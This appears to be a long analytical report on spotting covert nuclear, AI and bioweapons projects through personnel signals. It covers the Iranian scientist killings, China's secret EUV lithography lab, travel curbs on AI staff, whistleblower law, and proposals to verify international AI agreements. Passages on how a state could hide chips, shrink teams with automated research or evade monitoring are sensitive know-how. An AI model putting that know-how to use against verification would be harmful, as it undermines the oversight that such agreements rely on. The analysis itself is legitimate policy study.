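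### Did the killings delay a bomb?

The Institute argues that they did. Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'* quotes the Institute's view that Ahmadreza Zolfaghari Daryani, one of the few Iranians who could calculate a bomb's explosive yield, would be hard to replace. The argument depends on the tacit knowledge of AMAD's veterans, who had done the experiments that younger colleagues could only read about. FDD's sources said the first nine scientists killed in June 2025 had all worked on AMAD. Israel also threatened a much larger group over social media, which may have discouraged recruits.

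Iran had prepared for such losses. AMAD's staff wrote up their results before they dispersed. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Abbasi-Davani said that Iran should spread the science through its universities so that "no one can shut it down by assassinating people". Mohtashami, his doctoral student, is an example of how that could work. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* also describes knowledge spread across the atomic energy agency, the Revolutionary Guards, SPND and the universities. Even 20 deaths would be little more than 1% of SPND's estimated staff, and not all of the dead worked there, though losing senior people matters more than losing the same number of junior staff.

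The effect of the killings probably depends on the kind of bomb. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran's programme, told CNN that Iran still had enough uranium and knowledge for a simple gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another. She thought Iran could build one within one to two years of the war stopping. A warhead small enough for a missile would need more of the skills that the AMAD veterans had, so the killings have probably delayed it more.

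It is also unclear whether Iran had an active weapons project to delay. FDD's sources said that some of the scientists killed in June 2025 were working on a weapon, while American intelligence had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build one. If Iran had not decided to build a weapon, the killings only lengthened the time it would need if it later decided to. The bombing of laboratories and enrichment plants also lengthened that time, and nobody outside Iran can tell how much of the delay came from each.

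Grajewski called an Iranian bomb "just a matter of political will". The war may have strengthened that will. Its opening strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Iran had cited that ruling for years as proof that it did not want them.

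## Secrecy and hiring among AI and chip specialists since 2025

Engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, in southern China, have reportedly worked under false names to keep an industrial project secret. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former staff of the Dutch company ASML had built a prototype there of a machine for printing advanced computer chips. The machine is factory equipment, not a weapon, despite the nickname Reuters' sources gave the project. But the chips it prints could be used in AI systems and weapons as well as phones, and the United States has spent years trying to stop China from getting such machines.

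### ASML veterans in Shenzhen

The machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Lasers strike molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors focus this light to etch circuits onto silicon wafers. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, at around $250 million each, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. It built its first working prototype in 2001 but took until 2019 to reach commercial chip production. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) counts more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers.

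Much of what ASML's engineers know is tacit, and Reuters' sources said that copying the company's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. In 2019 China began aggressively recruiting semiconductor experts working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help buying a home, according to government policy documents that Reuters reviewed. The best targets were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, because they had the knowledge but fewer professional ties holding them back. Two Chinese employees still at ASML said that recruiters from the electronics company Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, had been approaching them since at least 2020.

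One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues who also had aliases, and his employers told him to use their false names at work. A person familiar with his recruitment gave this account, and a second person independently confirmed that recruits got false identity cards. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building, or even that they were there. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from older machines while a camera filmed each desk. Huawei's semiconductor staff often slept on site during the working week, and the company kept its teams apart so that few people knew the scope of the work.

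Outsiders could still have noticed a good deal, including policy documents from the hiring programme. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun, which reportedly helped to get the prototype working, advertised "uncapped" salaries on its website for researchers with doctorates in lithography. Lin Nan, who once headed ASML's work on light sources, moved to a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Chinese auctions were selling old ASML equipment as late as October 2025.

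From these signs, an analyst would have learned that China was hiring lithography specialists and trying to make EUV light. Neither was very surprising, since China openly wanted its own chip industry. The analyst would not have learned that a prototype was running in Shenzhen, or who had built it. ASML would have struggled to find out, because European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees, and it is not unusual for a retired engineer to return to the country of his birth. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China watcher who suggested that the Dutch authorities had allowed a "massive security failure". That seems harsh if the main complaint is that they failed to notice where retired engineers had moved, though the Dutch government is now developing rules for screening staff at institutions that hold sensitive knowledge.

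The project became public because people who knew about it talked to reporters. Most of the account comes from two anonymous sources, and others support particular parts. Huawei and the Chinese government did not respond to Reuters. The patents, job advertisement and policy documents make the hiring believable without the sources, but the claims about the prototype and the false names depend on the sources.

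The sources were also more optimistic than outsiders about how soon the machine would matter. In April 2025, when the prototype was reportedly already complete, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right, since the prototype produced EUV light but, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, had still made no working chips by August 2026. The government aimed for the first chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues would start any forecast of commercial-scale machines from the late 2030s. The two sets of dates are partly compatible, since a first working chip can come years before a machine that a factory can rely on.

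Other Chinese lithography work is much less secret. In mid-2026 Reuters used company and recruitment records to show that two lithography firms, Aishengna and Yuliangsheng, shared an address in Shanghai. That October a startup publicly demonstrated its own EUV light source (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). At 15 watts, the source was still years from being useful.

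### Permission to travel

China was recruiting chip engineers from abroad while making it harder for its own AI specialists to leave. The first reports were of advice rather than orders. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal wrote that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to a summary in the Taipei Times (2025), the officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as many in China believe happened to a Huawei executive arrested in Canada. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* adds that there was no formal ban and that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province.

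Within weeks there were reports of travel limits at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had startled American rivals that January. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the company or the government, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

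By May 2026 travel advice had apparently become a requirement. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. China had long held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state companies, but *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) points out that the focus on AI and the reach into private firms were new. It was unclear whether the limits depended on a person's rank or role. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) says that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

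In September Bloomberg reported that the limits had spread to some families. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips, though this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every family. A summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) adds that Beijing planned to extend the limits to more people. It also repeats Bloomberg's suggestion that the policy may force ambitious specialists to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave.

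These stories, repeated by dozens of outlets, come from a few reports by The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources. The best public evidence of official policy is a decree that took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows ministries to bar a citizen from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security". The authorities must normally explain an exit ban in writing, but they need not inform the person if an explanation might affect national security.

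*841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, finds that the decree creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving. The decree punishes people who have broken a rule, whereas the AI specialists reportedly need permission even though nobody accuses them of anything. If Bloomberg is right, their restrictions must rest on some other authority or on informal pressure.

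Chinese officials emphasized different concerns to English and Chinese readers. Xinhua's English announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focuses on safety warnings for tourists and never mentions technology. In a Chinese-language interview with Xinhua published the same day, officials said the regulation was meant to address problems including people leaving improperly and then illegally transferring technology abroad.

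The Ministry of Justice came closest to a denial in a notice carried by Beijing News (2026). The ministry said that people were misreading the decree if they thought it would make travel harder for ordinary people, and that anyone with a legitimate reason could still travel. The notice did not mention AI staff. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applied the rules only from actual cases.

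One such case had already arisen from a takeover dispute, not secret research. Meta had agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, for $2 billion. In spring 2026 Chinese officials demanded that Meta unwind the purchase, and they stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China. Somebody who knew only that two AI founders had failed to return to Singapore might have guessed that the state had recruited them.

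Official inquiries explained both the engineers' disappearance from the Chinese academies' membership lists and an American case that looked even more like the start of a secret project. In March 2025 Indiana University removed a prominent professor of computer security from its website and closed his email account, and the FBI searched his homes. For several days colleagues could not find out what had happened. Wired then reported that the university had been examining whether he had failed to disclose research money from China. His lawyer said he had not been arrested.

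### Papers delayed and author lists

AI companies have also become slower to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its internal review tougher and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its lead over rivals and had become reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its researchers' ability to publish.

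The arrangement resembles Gregory Breit's committee of 1940, which had colleagues review papers and held some back. But its purpose is commercial, and it covers a single company, which still publishes plenty of other research. A six-month delay also leaves no permanent gap, so an outsider who counted papers by year might barely notice it.

Some companies name the people who built a model but withhold how they built it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI published a long list of contributors and what they had worked on. It left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

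DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model explained how the company had trained the model to reason, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature that September. The company's author lists are unusually informative. The report on an earlier model, V3, lists engineers and researchers separately from data labellers and from business and compliance staff. It also uses an asterisk to mark anyone who has since left the team, which few employers disclose about their specialists.

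In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston used the author lists of five DeepSeek papers to look up where each researcher had studied and worked. They could trace the careers of about 200. More than half had never been attached to an institution outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American one, in many cases only briefly. The study also identified a core group who were named on all five papers. Zegart and Johnston wanted to know whether the United States was losing its advantage in training talent, but their method would work equally well for drawing up a watch list.

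The study traced about 200 authors, but The Decoder put DeepSeek's staff at about 130. The most likely explanation is that the papers name people who had left, and perhaps interns or staff employed by DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had about 200 employees of its own. An author list names people who contributed at any point in a paper's life, so it can be much longer than a list of staff on any one day. It also covers only work the company chooses to publish, so the study would have missed any second DeepSeek team whose work stayed unpublished.

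### Whistleblowers and the law

Staff at American AI companies can speak more freely than engineers in Shenzhen, but for years it was unclear how far the law would protect them. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help. Those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

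California has since filled part of that gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Since January 2026 it has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for warning the authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, but doesn't have to show that it broke the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's computers, and might be the first to notice an unexplained training run, would have to rely on California's older and more general whistleblower laws.

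The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for confidential reports in November 2025, and the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. However, it covers fewer kinds of warning, and a person who reports a danger that breaks no rule may have no protection.

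Public resignations have so far revealed more about disagreements inside companies than about hidden work. In February 2026, for example, the researcher Zoë Hitzig wrote in The New York Times that she had left OpenAI over its already announced decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The people who described the Shenzhen laboratory to Reuters disclosed much more without any of these protections, and asked not to be named.

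## Could tracking AI researchers reveal a covert AI project?

The chip laboratory in Shenzhen became public because people who knew about it talked to reporters. Several proposals for international limits on AI would encourage disclosures like that and add systematic tracking of researchers. No government has signed such an agreement, and one that did might promise to stop developing more powerful AI and then continue in secret. Tracking researchers would probably give other governments useful leads today, because few people have the necessary skills and a serious project would need many of them. The method will lose much of its value as AI systems take over the research.

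### How many people there are to watch

A list of AI researchers could contain a few hundred names or tens of millions, depending on who counts as one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It adds up the contributors that six developers named for their models and gets 2,708, with lists ranging from 168 people for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Other leading companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count, so the draft estimates about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies.

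The people essential to a project may number only in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a leading model. At the other extreme, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main AI hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, later settled on a figure of thousands or tens of thousands in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

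Even the careful counts are rough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists 529 contributors to Meta's Llama 3, while the draft treaty gives 559. Companies also define a contributor differently. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 has 287 names, 85 of them "core" contributors. Such lists leave out many people who would know a project existed without doing research for it, including the builders of its data centre.

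DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model names 199 people, so about 200 is a reasonable guess at the staff a covert project would need to build a strong model with 2025 methods. An intelligence service could manage a watch list of 20,000 people, but noticing when 200 of them disappear into the same project would be harder.

### What governments would do with the list

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protection and four include interviews or human intelligence, but only two include monitoring researchers' employment. Those two are the draft treaty and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Aaron Scher co-wrote both, so their support for the idea is not fully independent.

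The draft treaty would monitor the jobs of people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. It cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. That centre gave scientists a reason to stay visible, whereas a scheme that only monitored them could not rely on their goodwill.

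*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective against covert projects. Intelligence services could search payment records for signs of hiring or AI chip rentals, intercept messages, and talk to researchers and people close to them. Police could run stings, offering researchers work on a fake secret project to see who accepts. The rating is an informal judgement, since nobody has tried these measures against a hidden AI project.

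The proposals focus heavily on encouraging whistleblowers because unaided leaks are too rare to rely on. In Grimes's model, a project of 200 people would have about a 0.4% chance of exposure in five years at the lowest leak rate and about 21% at the highest. To raise the chance, Scher's catalogue suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report, but they warn that governments might see cash rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. The American rewards also come from fines on the wrongdoer, and a state that hides a project is unlikely to pay a fine, so somebody else would have to supply the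 money.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what motivated whistleblowers in other industries, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although it was rarely offered. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and half of them reported first to someone inside the organisation.

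Those figures describe famous whistleblowers who succeeded, about three-quarters of them in the United States. They are no guide to how many people kept quiet, or to how researchers would behave under a government that might imprison their whole family. In the cases with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. That would be a long time for an AI project to stay hidden, because the technology changes so quickly.

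Baker and colleagues describe a way to protect whistleblowers. An AI company would regularly send its relevant staff to an office that the foreign inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something. Inside, employees would compare their employer's declarations with what they knew from their own work. An engineer who had never heard of a secret project might still notice that the declared number of chips was wrong. Inspectors would pay rewards only after independently confirming an allegation, to discourage fabrications like Curveball's.

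The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews by letting inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government could oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but it would also keep them from disclosing a secret project run by their own government. Iraqi officials insisted on translating for their scientists after one scientist accidentally revealed something, and a government with a secret AI project would have the same reason to attend interviews.

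The proposals differ on lie detectors. Scher would fund research into better ones and thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues accept that a reliable detector would strengthen interviews, but decline to recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.

Anything a researcher said would be only a lead, and confirming it would usually require a visit. Under the draft treaty, a short-notice inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Taken literally, that would let either country block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspected states no right of refusal, but no member had used the convention's short-notice inspections when Scher wrote.

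### An example with 20,000 researchers

Suppose analysts follow 20,000 researchers, and 5% of them, or 1,000 people, stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons such as illness, parenthood or a job at a secretive company. If a covert project then recruits 200 of the researchers, the total rises to about 1,200.

If each researcher goes quiet independently, the yearly total varies by chance with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of:

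√(20,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = about 31

An extra 200 is more than six times that, so chance could hardly explain it. But the calculation assumes that the analysts know the ordinary rate is exactly 5%. A wave of new companies or a change in one large employer's publication policy could easily raise the rate to 6%, which would also produce 1,200 quiet researchers.

If the ordinary rate typically varies by about one percentage point from year to year, a total of 1,200 is only about 1.6 times as likely with the project as without it. It would raise an analyst's estimate of the chance that the project exists from 5% to about 8%. Even if analysts knew that the project existed, they could not tell from the silence alone who was in it, because five in six of the quiet researchers would be uninvolved.

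Clustering helps much more. Suppose that 400 people on the list specialise in running a single training process across thousands of chips, and that the project recruits 40 of them. About 20 others would have gone quiet anyway, so about 60 would be quiet in total, two-thirds of them because of the project. The ordinary rate would have to triple to produce the same number without a project. Location can help even more. If the 1,000 people who would ordinarily go quiet are spread evenly over 50 cities, each city has 20. A project that brings its 200 recruits to one city raises the number there to 220.

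| Group | Quiet for ordinary reasons | Quiet because of the project | Share in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 researchers | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| 400 specialists in one skill | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Researchers now in one city | 20 | 200 | 91% |

Changes of employer can also be a signal. If several dozen people leave one laboratory within a few months and none of them turns up at a competitor, an analyst should ask where they went.

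These examples assume that the analyst looks at the right group. In practice, an analyst would search hundreds of combinations of skill, employer and city. If 500 groups each had 400 members and no project existed, about one group would have 34 or more quiet researchers by chance, but practically never would any group have 60. A group could easily reach 60, though, if a company stopped publishing or a startup hired a whole team and didn't disclose its plans. The analyst would need to check for those explanations before suspecting a state. The location test also requires the current addresses of people who have gone quiet, so employment records would be more useful than journals alone.

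Some specialities are small enough to follow person by person. A state that wanted to defeat the monitoring devices proposed for AI chips would probably need experts in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students, and another put Europe's number at 200 or more. If ten of these researchers left the field together, their colleagues would notice.

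### Projects that would leave few gaps

Outsiders would not notice if researchers at companies that rarely publish went quiet. If 12,000 of the 20,000 people on the list already published nothing, and the project recruited evenly from the list, only about 80 of its 200 recruits would leave a publication gap. Job changes would reveal more, but people could also do secret work for a government in their existing jobs, as Rudolf Peierls did in Birmingham.

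A state could also use scientists who already work in secret institutions and were never on the list, like the ones Danny Stillman met in China's weapons laboratories. This would be harder in AI, because much of the practical skill of building the largest models belongs to people at private companies. Secret laboratories would probably have to recruit some of them to teach the rest, as Iran appears to have done with a former Soviet weapons scientist, but they would need only a few conspicuous recruits instead of 200. Baker and colleagues likewise think any method that depends on people talking is weaker against small, carefully vetted and closely watched teams.

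An agreement to halt AI research would cause thousands of researchers to stop publishing. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Most of the people on the list would then lose their jobs or change subjects. The ordinary rate of 5% would be useless in the first year or two, when a government might be most tempted to cheat. Monitoring employment would be most useful during that period, because it could distinguish a researcher who had moved to a hospital's software department from one who had disappeared.

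The early stages of AI research may also need very little equipment. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. For each improvement, he estimated the computing power used for the experiments in the original paper. About half could have been developed with no more than the computing power of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was developed on a single machine with about a hundredth of the computing power of those eight chips.

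Barnett's figures understate how much computing power research needs. They leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret. The hardware used to develop new improvements was also roughly doubling in power every year, and on that trend a typical improvement would take about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A few people with a rack of chips could therefore come up with good ideas without being noticed, but they would need far more hardware to learn which ideas were worth using.

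Personnel signals would matter most for projects too small to recognise in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in such images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cooling for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. They think detection gets much harder below 10,000, although that threshold comes from a single open study and intelligence services may do better. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice if a state tried hard to hide it. But smaller sites also employ fewer people, so a leak is less likely.

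### When AI systems do the research

Automating AI research threatens personnel signals more than any of these problems does. Until AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project needs both human experts and chips. After that, "only compute is needed", according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A government can then run as many copies of an AI system that does research as its chips allow, without recruiting people whose colleagues might notice that they had moved or stopped attending conferences.

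Even partial automation would make a covert project much harder to detect. Suppose AI tools let 20 people do the work of the 200 in the example. The yearly total of quiet researchers would rise by 20, from 1,000 to 1,020, which is less than the ordinary chance variation of 31. Even an analyst who knew the ordinary rate exactly would see nothing unusual. At Grimes's highest leak rate, the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 21% to about 2%.

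As of mid-2026, leading AI companies were trying to automate the jobs of their own engineers and researchers, but humans remained important to the work, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Scher expects this to change substantially within several years. He thinks that by the time an agreement came into force, AI systems would probably be doing a large share of the research, and perhaps all of it.

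AI agents can reduce the number of people a project needs long before they replace everyone. One engineer directing ten agents may do the work of several people. If Scher is right about the pace, a covert project started in 2028 could need far fewer people than one started in 2026, so a watch list of researchers will probably be useful only for the next few years.

Baker and colleagues expect that even a fully automated project would have leaders who ordered it and staff who built and maintained its data centre. It would also have suppliers of chips, cooling equipment and electricity. Analysts could track these people instead, but the signals would be weaker, because an electrician who spends a year on a building site and says little about it is much less unusual than a famous scientist who stops publishing.

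Baker and colleagues also mention that AI systems could act as whistleblowers. An agreement could require developers to train them to refuse forbidden research and report it. A violator could remove that training, but whoever did the work could reveal the violation. The idea assumes that developers can train such behaviour reliably. Automation would also have one advantage for inspectors, since monitoring an AI system raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person.

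### Plan A and its missing chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, tries to quantify what a state could hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, stress that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. It would replace the race to build superintelligent AI with roughly a decade of slower development in the open. The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China, so each would need to know whether the other was cheating.

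The estimate starts with chips. Under the deal, manufacturers would send new chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors would check that they did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and that governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. The AI Futures Project thinks governments would account for 98.5% of existing chips this way.

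For the missing remainder, Plan A assumes a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It gives an 80% chance that such an effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate of the amount diverted is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world today may be impossible to trace to an owner. Plan A's median assumes a much larger world stock, since the total would have to be above 100 million for 1.5 million to be at most 1.4% of it.

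The figure of 1.5 million chips is what a state might divert at the start. It doesn't allow for the chance that others discover the project later, including through evidence from people. At the efficiency of an H100, that many chips would draw about 1,500 megawatts, enough for 150 sites of the size that satellites can usually recognise. Such a project would need builders, technicians and managers in many places for years, and any of them could talk. The plan also depends on much better lie detectors and ways of checking what AI chips are doing without exposing company secrets, both expected by 2040, to make both governments very confident that no covert project exists.

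Evidence about people can reinforce evidence about chips. If a hidden project had a 30% chance of escaping the search for chips and a 40% chance of escaping discovery through people, it would escape both 12% of the time, assuming the two were independent. But a security service good enough to hide the chips would probably also be good at choosing and watching the staff, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 12% and 30%.

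Plan A might also weaken personnel signals, because legal research would happen in the open and a covert project could read about new methods instead of hiring the people who invented them. The plan tries to limit this by getting more of its progress from added computing power and less from new algorithms, which spread easily. The AI Futures Project calls its model of covert projects a best guess and says its own members had different intuitions about it. The model's numbers are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. The number of chips diverted before the deal matters a great deal, and tracking researchers would do little to prevent that diversion.

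### Privacy, repression and suspicion by nationality

If a system tracks 20,000 people to find 200, nearly all of the people it tracks have done nothing wrong. In the example, 1,000 innocent researchers would look suspicious every year, some of them because they were ill or had lost their jobs. An inquiry could harm them, especially if their employer or the press heard about it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that governments could use its measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The risk varies a lot between measures. A protected telephone line for whistleblowers intrudes on almost nobody, while monitoring software can record everything a researcher does on a work computer. Governments could also use a treaty as a pretext to keep files on scientists who criticise them. A list of scientists could also help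 assassins choose targets for killings like those in Iran.

Nationality is no basis for treating a researcher as a suspect, even if a project recruits from only one country. Recruiters for the Shenzhen laboratory sought out Chinese-born engineers who had worked at ASML, so an analyst might decide to watch everyone with that background. Suppose that 6,000 of the 20,000 researchers come from the suspected country and that the project recruits only from them. Knowing that a researcher came from that country would raise the chance that they were involved from 1% to just over 3%. A particular skill combined with an unexplained move would be much better evidence and would apply to everybody equally.

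Singling out a nationality would also make the method less effective. Researchers with friends and former colleagues in their home country are the most likely to hear about a secret project there. They have less reason to report a rumour if they expect to be investigated themselves, and foreign researchers may also fear losing their visas. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers in the United States S visas, which exist for informants. Scher and colleagues would count visa cancellation as forbidden retaliation.

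The proposals include other safeguards. Interviewers would ask only questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Automated tools could review a company's code and show inspectors only signs of a violation. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to projects that use thousands of AI chips, which would exempt most academics. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement.

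Many of these safeguards protect the secrets of companies and states better than they protect the individual researchers on the list. Researchers would also need a way to see and correct their records, and a date by which those records would be deleted. Without such protections, more of them might leave the field or stop publishing to avoid attention, which would raise the share of researchers who go quiet for reasons unrelated to a covert project.

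## Could tracking biologists reveal a covert weapons project?

Biologists are much harder to track than AI researchers because there are so many more of them. Millions of people probably have basic laboratory training, and a small weapons team could recruit from them without leaving a visible gap. Tracking would work better if the team needed a skill that only a few hundred people have. Biosecurity researchers disagree about how often a weapons project would need such people, and AI may be reducing the need.

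### From a million biologists to a hundred

American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, according to official figures cited in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). At that rate they would award more than 1.3 million in ten years, although some people earn two degrees and many never work in a laboratory. About 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, also compete in iGEM, a contest to engineer new biological systems.

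Suppose analysts could follow a million biologists, of whom 5%, or 50,000, stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons. That number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 218. A covert team of 20 would add less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A count of 50,020 would be only about 1.004 times as likely if the project existed as if it didn't, so an analyst who had given the project a 5% chance of existing would still put the chance at about 5%.

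Now suppose the team needs three people with a skill that only 100 specialists have. About five of the 100 would ordinarily stop publishing in a given year, and the project raises that to about eight. Without a project, eight or more would stop in about one year in eight. A count of eight has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, which raises a 5% suspicion to about 13%. If the project took ten of the specialists, about 15 would stop publishing, which would almost never happen by chance. An analyst can also ask about eight people one at a time, which nobody could do for 50,000.

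Tracking biologists, like tracking AI researchers, works only if the analyst has picked the right speciality and its members normally publish. Many biologists at vaccine companies or defence laboratories do not. An epidemic could also cause a false alarm by pulling much of a speciality into emergency work at once, as war did with physicists. And most of a large programme's staff, like Biopreparat's, would not be specialists.

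### How rare is the necessary skill?

Much of the case that the relevant group is small comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive, and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend. According to her university's summary of an interview with her (George Mason University, 2024), even a thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not easily turn into weapons expertise. Scientists learn much of their practice from one another, and new tools bring problems that take new expertise to solve.

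Kathleen Vogel has also written a book that stresses tacit knowledge. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, contrasts this view with the usual one, that simpler techniques and widely available microbes make an attack ever more likely. The usual view led an American commission to predict in 2008 that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. The prediction failed, but this only weakly supports Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since people who could make such a weapon may not have wanted to.

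In an earlier article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) adds that covert programmes suffer most, because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge among staff. A government can bring its specialists together so that they learn from each other, but outsiders may then notice that they have moved, while leaving them where they are and limiting their contact slows the work.

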